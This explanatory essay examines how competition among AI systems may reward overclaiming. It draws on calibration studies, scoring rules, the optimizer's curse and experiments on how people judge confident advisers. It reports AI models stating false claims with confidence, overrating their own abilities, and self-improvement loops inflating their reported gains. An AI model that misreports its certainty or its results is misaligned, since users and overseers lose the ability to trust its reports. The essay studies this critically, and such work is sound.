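# Competition among AI systems and the pressure to overclaim

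## What overclaiming is and how buyers choose among AI systems

People who choose among AI systems usually see how sure a system sounds before they can find out how often it is right. Suppose a shop owner asks two systems whether a shipment will clear customs by Friday. One replies "Yes, it will," and the other replies "Probably, about 70%." On questions of this kind, each picks the correct answer 70 times in 100. If the owner has to choose between them based only on these replies, the first may well look like the better product. With a record of the last hundred replies from each, the owner would see that the first system had been wrong thirty times without warning, and that the second system's 70% was accurate.

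An adviser here is any person or AI system that gives answers, forecasts or recommendations and wants to be chosen. A buyer is whoever does the choosing, which could be a user, a company or another piece of software. An adviser overclaims when it states more certainty, knowledge or ability than the evidence supports, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The worry about competition is that buyers who choose advisers by how confident they sound will drive out those who state their uncertainty accurately. Whether that happens depends a lot on what buyers can see and when they can see it.

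### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. For example, 80% of the claims a calibrated adviser makes with 80% confidence are true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that calibration is separate from accuracy and is a property of many answers taken together. In the shipment example, with a third system added, each system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, but the systems differ in calibration.

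| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Constant | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Discerning | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Discerning | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The flat system overclaims by 30 points. The constant system is perfectly calibrated but not much help, because it reports 70% for every answer and the owner can't tell which ones to double-check. The discerning system is also calibrated, and it gives higher numbers to reliable answers than to those with about a 50% chance of being right.

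Researchers measure these two qualities separately. Expected calibration error groups answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers. It is 0.30 for the flat system and zero for the other two. AUROC, a ranking measure, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. The flat and constant systems score 0.5, which means their confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The discerning system scores about 0.74.

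A language model's confidence also appears in more than one form. The model assigns internal probabilities to its words, it can write "80% sure" when a prompt asks for a number, and it can hedge or decline to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model may be well calibrated in one of these forms and badly calibrated in another. Buyers mostly see only the text, so the written forms matter most for competition.

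### Three forms of overclaiming

**An answer can overclaim by expressing too much certainty**, as the flat shipment reply does. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a messier case. Sánchez was drafting a paper with help from Anthropic's model Fable 5, which produced accurate tables of results and, in the same tone, three false statements about how the study worked. Sánchez caught them only by checking the files. This is a single incident, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

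**Guessing instead of abstaining.** Abstaining means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A guess stated in the same way as a known fact overstates what the adviser knows, even if it turns out to be right. Models differ a good deal in how often they guess, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest guessing rate on the AA-Omniscience test in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The test's set-up also affects how often models abstain. None of the six models that Sánchez tested on document questions ever abstained, but the format required an answer and abstaining earned no credit.

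**Inflated claims about one's own abilities** come before the work, and an adviser often makes them to get it. In August 2026 Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis for which it rated its chance of settling them at 50% or more. They recorded its forecast for each and let it try. They dropped 13 that were already solved or badly posed. For the remaining 87, the forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, and the model found 9.

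The model settled nine conjectures, which is a striking result in itself. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.71. Its forecasts were therefore useful for deciding where to start, but badly wrong as probabilities. One reason for caution is that the model picked its own problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher, so the list probably overrepresented problems that looked easier than they were.

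Coding tasks avoid that selection problem, since the experimenters choose them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated itself. In a further experiment, they offered each model nine work contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, with tasks chosen so that the model could do about half. As failures accumulated, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back to accepting roughly half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were sensible given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. On longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models tested became more overconfident as they worked. These are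 older models, and within the Claude family, overconfidence on the short tasks fell as general capability rose.

### Cheap talk and proper scoring rules

Stated confidence is usually cheap talk, the game theorists' term for messages that can be sent without expense or effort and that the receiver cannot verify on arrival. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time, a rival is right 60% of the time, and both want the job. If buyers hired whoever wrote "90% sure", the weaker adviser would write it too. A buyer who realizes this has good reason to ignore the number, so the better adviser cannot show its quality through words alone.

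Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. A hiker who asks a friend whether a bridge is safe can take "probably" at face value, because the friend gains nothing by exaggerating. An adviser who wants to be chosen has a reason to exaggerate.

A proper scoring rule changes this by attaching a consequence to the number once the outcome is known. It scores probability forecasts in such a way that reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected score. The quadratic rule is the standard example. It pays

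1 − (y − x)²

where x is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports x can expect

0.7 × [1 − (1 − x)²] + 0.3 × [1 − x²] = 0.79 − (x − 0.7)²

The last term is a penalty for any distance between report and belief, in either direction, so the best report is x = 0.7.

| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
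|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The square keeps the rule from rewarding overclaiming. If the rule instead awarded x when the event happens and 1 − x when it does not, the same forecaster would expect 0.3 + 0.4x. This is highest at x = 1, so the forecaster would expect to do best by claiming a certainty they do not hold.

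Under the quadratic rule, the three systems that each got 70 of 100 questions right average 0.70 for the flat one, 0.79 for the constant one and 0.83 for the discerning one. The rule rewards useful distinctions as well as calibration. Expected calibration error does not reward such distinctions, because a system can push it toward zero just by stating its average accuracy every time, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain. Many studies report the Brier score, which is the squared error (y − x)² on its own, so lower is better. Khaitan and colleagues' mathematician-model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% for every conjecture.

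The rule works only if someone records the forecast and later learns the outcome, and if the adviser aims for the best average score. These conditions are often not met when buyers choose among AI systems.

### What buyers see before and after choosing

AI systems get picked in at least six common ways, including through arenas, automatic routing and agent marketplaces. An arena is a site that ranks AI systems by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote. In automatic routing, software sends each request to one of several models. In an agent marketplace, AI agents offer to do tasks for a price.

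| Route | What the buyer sees before choosing | What the buyer sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Advertising, recommendations, perhaps a free trial | One answer at a time, few of which the user checks |
| Arena | Two anonymous answers side by side | The models' names; often no word on which answer was right |
| Benchmark table | Ranks and scores on standard tests | Results on the buyer's own tasks, which may differ |
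| Company purchasing | Demonstrations, references, perhaps a pilot on the company's data | Usage logs, complaints, errors that staff catch |
| Automatic routing | Price, speed, past scores, sometimes a confidence number | Whether the output passed a check, if there is one |
| Agent marketplace | A description, a price, perhaps ratings or a stated chance of success | The delivered work and any test of it |

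Arena voters are in the weakest position to judge calibration, since they choose after seeing a single pair of answers and usually before any outcome is known. A company that runs a long pilot is in the strongest position, at least if it records the stated confidence next to the result. Even a long wait helps little with what economists call credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Much legal and medical advice is like this for a layperson. Code that has to pass a test suite is much easier to judge.

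Published information does little to fill the gap. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine covered dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, which OpenAI's older GPT-4 report had included. They meant the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The leaderboard previews at Scale Labs, which runs tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, show each model's rank, name and score with a margin of error. That margin reflects how precisely the score was measured, not how confident the model was in each answer.

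Sellers also publish their own comparison tables, and the figures can change after publication. In September 2026, OpenAI changed several benchmark figures for its GPT-6 Astra model after posting the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported. Some of the new figures were better for Astra, and some were worse for models from its rival Anthropic. A buyer looking at the table has little way to tell whether such changes are honest corrections.

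### How well calibrated current models are

Models have been overconfident on average, with large differences between models and between tasks. In the broadest recent measurement, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions, covering trivia, science, reading, logic puzzles, the detection of false answers, and life expectancy. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time.

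That nine-point gap is an average, and the gap varied strongly with difficulty. Models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. The life-expectancy questions show this most clearly, because the true odds can be computed from official US tables. A model had to guess a person's age at death and state its confidence that the guess was within a given number of years. With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by less than the true chance did. The average gap therefore depends heavily on how hard the test is, so a claim that a model "is overconfident by nine points" means little unless the reader knows what questions were asked.

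Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this task. They stated 53.5% on average and scored 54.2%, while ordinary chat models stated 66.5% and scored 52.8%. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025. The study excluded 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because it had no rule for scoring them, though it described such hedging as promising for users.

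Forecasting questions are a harder test, since no model can have memorised the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on the KalshiBench benchmark, using 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after the models' training data ended. All five were overconfident. GPT-5.2 averaged 80.1% confidence and 65.3% accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 73.8% confidence and 69.3% accuracy.

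Nel also reports much larger calibration errors for most of the models, but these are probably inflated. Nel asked the models for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 almost certainly rated its own answer instead, since it answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50% only once. Scoring those numbers as chances of "yes" turns a confident, correct "no" into a large error. Comparing average confidence with accuracy avoids this problem and still shows gaps of about 4 to 16 points. The scoring problem also weakens Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration, since that conclusion rests largely on GPT-5.2's calibration error.

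Some newer models are underconfident. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types and still tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. It was right 55% of the time, and nearly all its confidence ratings were either close to 25% or above 80%. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Some of the underconfidence comes from questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. Models gave 25% confidence on these questions but were right more often than that, presumably because some options were more plausible than others.

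In Sánchez's tests from September 2026, how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy depended on the task. On an easy chart-reading quiz, Fable 5 stated 89.3% confidence and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9%, and both got 97.1% right. On harder questions about a folder of financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol still stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5's confidence on its high-confidence answers was close to its accuracy when the folder held only relevant documents, and about five points too high when Sánchez added irrelevant ones. The document test had only 41 questions. A later audit also found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller than these figures.

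*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models with published results, by having them research and forecast 287 events using only information from before July 2026. Expected calibration error, which does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5. The two models were less than one point apart on the paper's 100-point accuracy index, so a buyer comparing only their accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

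## Why the winning claim tends to be too high

The winning claim can be too high even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose ten AI systems are equally good at a company's work, and each would answer 70% of its questions correctly in the long run. Each developer tests its system on a separate random sample of 84 questions and reports its exact score. With so few questions, luck shifts the scores by a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so one developer might report 64% and another 76%. The ten scores are right on average, but the company hires the system with the highest one. Over many such contests, the winning score would average 77.7%, while the winning systems would answer only 70% of the company's questions correctly.

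The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that makes the winning report 7.7 points too high on average. It falls below the truth only when all ten reports do, which happens about once in 1,024 contests.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It arises when estimates are unbiased but noisy, meaning each is right on average but can err in either direction. Whoever picks the highest estimate is partly picking the largest upward error. Adding competitors makes this worse, even if the new ones are just as honest.

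| Equally able systems | Average excess of the top report, in standard deviations | With 5-point errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 10.2 points |

Real differences in ability weaken the curse, because the best system then often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing equals one standard deviation of the error, the top estimate is 0.54 standard deviations too high, and the buyer picks the best option 73% of the time. At twice that spacing, the excess is 0.21 and the buyer picks correctly 92% of the time. The original paper gave the two excesses as only 0.22 and 0.05, so differences in ability reduce the curse less than it first reported.

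Expecting too much from the winner is a different problem from picking the wrong winner. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two and call the loss from a wrong pick "regret". In the ten-system example, regret is zero because every system is equally good. But the company is still worse off if it paid more or cut back on human checking because it expected 77.7% accuracy.

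### The curse on AI leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflated the top scores on 14 AI benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on the full set. Then they scaled this excess to the size of the full benchmark. By this estimate, the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The largest correction was on a LiveBench test of instruction following with only 50 tasks, where the leader's score dropped from 86.8% to 82.9%.

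On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the scores of the two tied leaders among 173 systems from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked winners using half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it.

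These excesses are mostly much smaller than 7.7 points, partly because many benchmarks have far more than 84 tasks and partly because all the models attempt the same tasks. A batch of easy tasks therefore raises every score without changing the order much. If the ten systems in the example shared half of their error variance, the average excess would fall from 7.7 points to 5.4. Besides luck in the choice of tasks, scores are also inflated when a company privately tests many variants of a model and publishes the best result.

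### How a buyer can correct for it

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes at length, is to treat each claim as uncertain evidence and combine it with what the buyer already knew. In the simplest case, with bell-shaped distributions and independent errors, this gives

revised estimate = m + b × (claim − m), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

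Here m is the average true ability of systems of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of true ability among them, and s is the standard deviation of the error in this claim. The factor b, which lies between 0 and 1, pulls or "shrinks" the claim toward the average, and it pulls noisy claims more strongly than precise ones.

Shrinking the claims doesn't change their order when all are equally noisy; it only lowers the buyer's expectations of the winner. But it can change which claim the buyer chooses when some rest on more evidence than others. Suppose m is 70% and τ is 5 points.

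| System | Claim | Test questions | Error (s) | b | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinly tested | 80% | 21 | 10 points | 0.20 | 72% |
| Well tested | 77% | 525 | 2 points | 0.86 | 76% |

A buyer who takes claims at face value hires the lightly tested system, although the well-tested one is probably better. Among equally able systems, those with the least evidence are the most likely to make the highest claim. So a system that has tested itself carefully is at a disadvantage with such a buyer, even if no rival is dishonest.

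To use the formula, the buyer has to know m, τ and s, and roughly how far the errors are shared. The error s is usually the easiest to find, because the buyer can calculate it from the number of test questions or a published margin of error. The true spread τ is harder to find because buyers see only the claims, which vary partly through luck. If the errors are independent, the variance of the claims is about τ² + s², so a buyer who knows s can subtract s² to estimate τ². In the ten-system example, luck alone explains the spread of the claims, so the buyer should conclude that τ is close to zero and expect about 70% from every system. A buyer who wrongly assumed a τ of 5 points would remove only half of the excess and still overestimate the winner by 3.8 points.

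An imperfect correction can still help. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real-world evaluations at Meta, even when the method's assumptions were substantially wrong. Buyers can also do without a prior by choosing a system on one set of questions and measuring it on another. Berman and colleagues found that a version of this gave the least biased estimates when the options were close in quality. The uncorrected averages did best when the options differed a lot, or when the only aim was to pick the best one.

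A developer could also shrink its own claim toward the average before publishing it. The ten developers' reports are unbiased, because each system's score would average 70% over many tests. But they are not calibrated, because systems with a reported score of 78% still perform at 70%. Suppose now that true abilities vary around an average of 70%, with a standard deviation (τ) of 5 points, and that two developers each measure 80% on 84 questions. One shrinks its claim to 75% to make it calibrated, and the other reports 80%. A buyer who doesn't correct for luck chooses the second system, even though the evidence for both is the same.

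### Measuring drift with the Price equation

The optimizer's curse describes a single choice. In a market, buyers choose repeatedly and the systems they choose gain users, so the average level of overclaiming among systems in use can rise or fall. An equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology expresses this change exactly. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that it applies equally well outside biology, and Andersen (2004), in *Population Thinking, Price's Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution*, recommends it for studying how economies change.

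Let z be the number of points by which a system overclaims, and let w be its relative growth, which is its own growth factor divided by the market's average. All averages are weighted by each system's share of use at the start. A system's new share is its old share times w, so the new average of overclaiming is the average of w × (z + Δz), where Δz is the change within that system. Subtracting the old average, and using the fact that w averages 1, gives

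change in average overclaiming = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

The covariance is positive when the systems that overclaim more also grow faster. The last term covers changes within the systems, weighted toward those that grow.

Suppose three systems start with equal shares, and none of them changes its own behaviour.

| System | Overclaims by | Growth factor | Relative growth (w) | New share |
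|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 points | 1.0 | 0.91 | 30.3% |
| Middling | 10 points | 1.1 | 1.00 | 33.3% |
| Boastful | 20 points | 1.2 | 1.09 | 36.4% |

The average moves from 10 points to about 10.6, and the covariance is 0.6. If instead the calibrated system grows by a factor of 1.2 and the boastful one by a factor of 1.0, the average falls to about 9.4. One round makes little difference, but ten rounds at the same growth rates would bring the average to 15.3 in the first case and 4.7 in the second.

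The ten-round figures assume that growth rates stay the same. The equation doesn't justify that assumption, because it is an identity that splits up a change that has already happened. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes that the covariance may be different in the next round. Buyers who have had bad experiences with the boastful system might leave it.

The equation also doesn't explain why the covariance has the sign it does. A boastful system might grow because buyers like confident answers, or because it is cheaper or more accurate. Choosing systems for capability could also reduce overclaiming. Among the Claude models that Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested, the more capable ones were less overconfident on short coding tasks, so buyers who chose among those models for capability alone would have lowered average overclaiming. Whether competition rewards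 overclaiming is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between markets.

### Three sources of drift

The covariance measures **selection among fixed systems**, which can happen without anyone changing their behaviour or intending anything. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated a similar process among research laboratories and found that rewards for publishing more lowered the quality of research and increased false discoveries, whatever the individual researchers intended. This kind of selection requires differences between systems, and it can't push the average beyond the most extreme system already in use. In the three-system example, average overclaiming could approach 20 points but never exceed it.

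**Deliberate exaggeration** has no such ceiling, because advisers change what they report in order to win. In the ten-system contest, each developer wins one time in ten if all are honest. If one adds 8 points to its report and the other nine stay honest, its chance of winning rises to about 54%, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Forecasters who want to win a contest can be similarly tempted to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

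**Retraining on winning answers** also changes the systems themselves, and can make them overclaim without anyone intending it. A developer might train its next model on the answers that users preferred. If those answers tended to sound too sure, the new model can learn to sound too sure, even if market shares don't change.

Repeatedly keeping the best-scoring version can also mislead developers about their own progress. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, score each rewrite on a small set of questions, and keep it if it beat the current version. The models' weights stayed the same. When the loop reused the same 16 questions throughout, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 fresh ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

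Some of the reported progress was not real. Hu and Tang ran the loop four times on each of two tasks, giving the newer Qwen3.5-4B 16 questions and a starting instruction that already worked well. The reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on fresh questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results over whole runs. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

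## How people choose between confident and cautious advice

Buyers' choices make overclaiming more common only if advisers who overclaim attract more buyers than those who don't. Psychologists have tested this for more than twenty years, mostly with human advisers, and the results depend on how an adviser phrases doubt and how easily buyers can check the advice.

### Advisers who compete for buyers

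Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran the experiments that come closest to a market. In one study, advisers competed to sell their advice. In another, each adviser had a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both studies, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. In a third study, the advisers differed in quality, and competition still increased overconfidence.

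Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a 2009 reprint of a New Scientist article about Moore's work, describes what appears to be the same set-up. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had picked. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave more and more precise answers as the rounds went on. This trend disappeared when guessers could only accept or refuse a single adviser's advice.

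In later rounds, the guessers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

Buyers moved toward the confident advisers, and the advisers themselves became more confident, so both terms of the Price equation seem to have been positive. Competition probably mattered because an adviser with one customer only has to seem better than the customer's own guess, while an adviser with three rivals has to seem more confident than all of them. An AI system usually can't become more confident from one customer to the next, but its developer can retrain it on the answers customers bought.

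### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge the "confidence heuristic". In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who stated the chance that various stocks would rise. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the two that tested for it, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed. Wake Forest University (2001) reported that the advisers assessed 24 stocks and that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

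The students saw how each stock turned out but didn't notice the overconfidence, and the study's design may explain why. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes two advisers who always predicted the same direction, with the overconfident one adding 15 percentage points to the calibrated one's confidence. If the calibrated adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the other said 80%. Both picked the right direction for 18 of the 24 stocks, and for those 18 the overconfident adviser's number was closer to what happened.

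Suppose, to simplify, that the calibrated adviser had said 75% every time and the overconfident one had said 90%. The overconfident adviser would have come closer on 18 stocks and the calibrated adviser on 6, so a student who counted how often each came closer would hire the overconfident one. But the calibrated adviser would have the better average score under the quadratic scoring rule, 0.81 against 0.79, because the rule penalises large misses heavily.

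Choosing the more confident adviser is often sensible because, as Moore pointed out, people tend to give narrower ranges on subjects they know well. Confidence is a less dependable sign of skill when a buyer compares AI systems. In Nel's forecasting test, for example, GPT-5.2 was more confident than Claude Opus 4.5 but less accurate.

### When mistakes come to light

Confidence can also backfire. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on testimony. The British Psychological Society describes a case with two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. People at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake was unrelated to the accident,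 but it showed that the confident witness could be sure and wrong.

In a follow-up, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) had participants choose between two opposing witnesses. Whom they believed depended on whether a witness had been confident when right and unsure when wrong, not on confidence or accuracy alone. The researchers' explanation is that people presume an adviser is calibrated until they get evidence about it. When buyers know nothing about accuracy, this "presumption of calibration" and the confidence heuristic both predict that the more confident adviser wins. Their predictions differ once errors become visible.

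Sah and her colleagues tested this with money at stake. They showed 184 people, mostly students, head-and-shoulder photographs of strangers and asked them to estimate each stranger's weight by assigning probabilities to ten-pound ranges. Participants then saw which range a fictional adviser favored and how confident the adviser claimed to be, and could revise their answers. They earned lottery tickets under a version of the quadratic scoring rule.

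The experimenters set the advisers' confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers had an average confidence of 95%, and cautious ones 30%. Accurate advisers were right about all of the first five photographs, and inaccurate ones were wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight each time, and at the end they rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. The second study, with 377 people, included a group that received the same free feedback.

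| Adviser | Credibility, first study | Credibility, second study with free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Cautious and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Cautious and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Confidence hurt inaccurate advisers more than it helped accurate ones. In the second study, its benefit to accurate advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Sah and colleagues also measured persuasion, or how far participants moved toward the advice, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). In the first study, accurate advisers scored 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no clear difference.

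Overclaiming may still be a winning strategy when outcomes are visible, because real advisers are right some of the time. In the first study, confidence gains an adviser 0.33 points when the adviser is right and loses 0.61 when the adviser is wrong. If a mixed record earns a weighted average of the ratings in the table, which is a rough extrapolation, constant confidence would raise the average rating of anyone right more than about 65% of the time. In the second study, the threshold is about 81%. Many AI systems exceed both thresholds on everyday questions. But the witness experiments suggest that a single confident error can do disproportionate damage, which would push the threshold up.

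### Paying to check

The second study also varied participants' access to feedback on the adviser's accuracy. One group got it free, another got none, and a third could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table gives persuasion scores for each group.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
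|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| One lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, the difference in persuasiveness between confident and cautious advisers could have been due to chance. Without feedback, confident advisers were much more persuasive, and accuracy made no difference because participants couldn't see it. Participants rated confident, accurate advisers as less credible without feedback (3.54) than with free feedback (4.41), but followed their advice just as closely. So people may say in a survey that they distrust unproven confidence and still follow confident advice.

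I would expect a price on checking to make people check whichever adviser could do the most harm.

Participants bought feedback an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was cautious and 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. About 53% of those with a cautious adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Overclaiming therefore partly protects an adviser from the checks that would expose it.

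Among participants who never bought feedback, confident advisers scored 0.83 on persuasion and cautious ones 0.42. Among those who bought some, confident advisers scored 0.67 and cautious ones 0.68. This fits the idea that checking removes the advantage of confidence, though people who choose to check may differ in other ways. Each participant had only one adviser, so the experiment measured trust and influence, not whom people would hire.

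### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

An adviser can be cautious by sounding unsure of their own judgement or by stating confidently that the outcome is uncertain. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the two in 11 studies, in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes how participants judged advisers who made sports predictions. They rated advisers who began with "I am not sure, but I think" lower than those who said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game. Advisers who gave the Cubs a 57% chance, or called them "more likely" to win, did no worse than those who claimed certainty, and sometimes did better. The same was true of advisers who gave a range, such as 197 to 217 total points in a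 basketball game.

In two of the studies, participants chose between advisers, which is closer to what customers do, and they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice. This is the best evidence that an honest adviser can compete on words alone, and it conflicts with a simple reading of the confidence heuristic. The topic probably contributed to the result, because sports fans know that nobody can be certain who will win a baseball game, and a flat prediction may sound naive to them. A user who asks an AI system about a tax rule may expect a definite answer to exist, and may take "70%" to mean that the system doesn't know it.

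The one exception was that participants disliked it when otherwise confident advisers added "probably". The cautious system in the shipment example replied "Probably, about 70%," and might do better to give only the number.

INSEAD Knowledge reports that participants also preferred stated chances of 73% or 85% to ones close to 50%. Advisers therefore have an incentive to overclaim even when they all give probabilities. An adviser who believes the chance is 55% but says 75% still sounds appropriately uncertain and is likely to make a better impression.

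In a later paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people act on uncertain advice. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted scores in upcoming sports games. Participants made their own forecast and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points, while others saw the same guess with a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose which forecast to submit for a bonus.

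Across the ten sports studies, adding the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. The likelihood increased in nine of the studies, and the increase was statistically significant in five. The effect is small, but it is evidence against the view that stating uncertainty drives buyers away.

The confidence interval helped bad advice as well. In some conditions, Gaertig and Simmons supplied partly or wholly random forecasts, which were worse on average than the participants' own. The interval's effect did not depend on the quality of the advice or on whether participants had seen the adviser's past results. Advisers can therefore benefit from giving an interval that nobody checks, whether or not it is accurate, so making cautious language popular would not by itself make advisers calibrated.

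### Confident and cautious answers from AI

People also respond to the wording of AI answers. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. They showed participants hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. The answer was hidden, so only the wording could influence the decision.

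On average, participants relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time. Rathi and colleagues separately measured how often models' strongly worded answers to multiple-choice exam questions were wrong.

| Language | Reliance on strongly worded replies | Strongly worded GPT-4o replies that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
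| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

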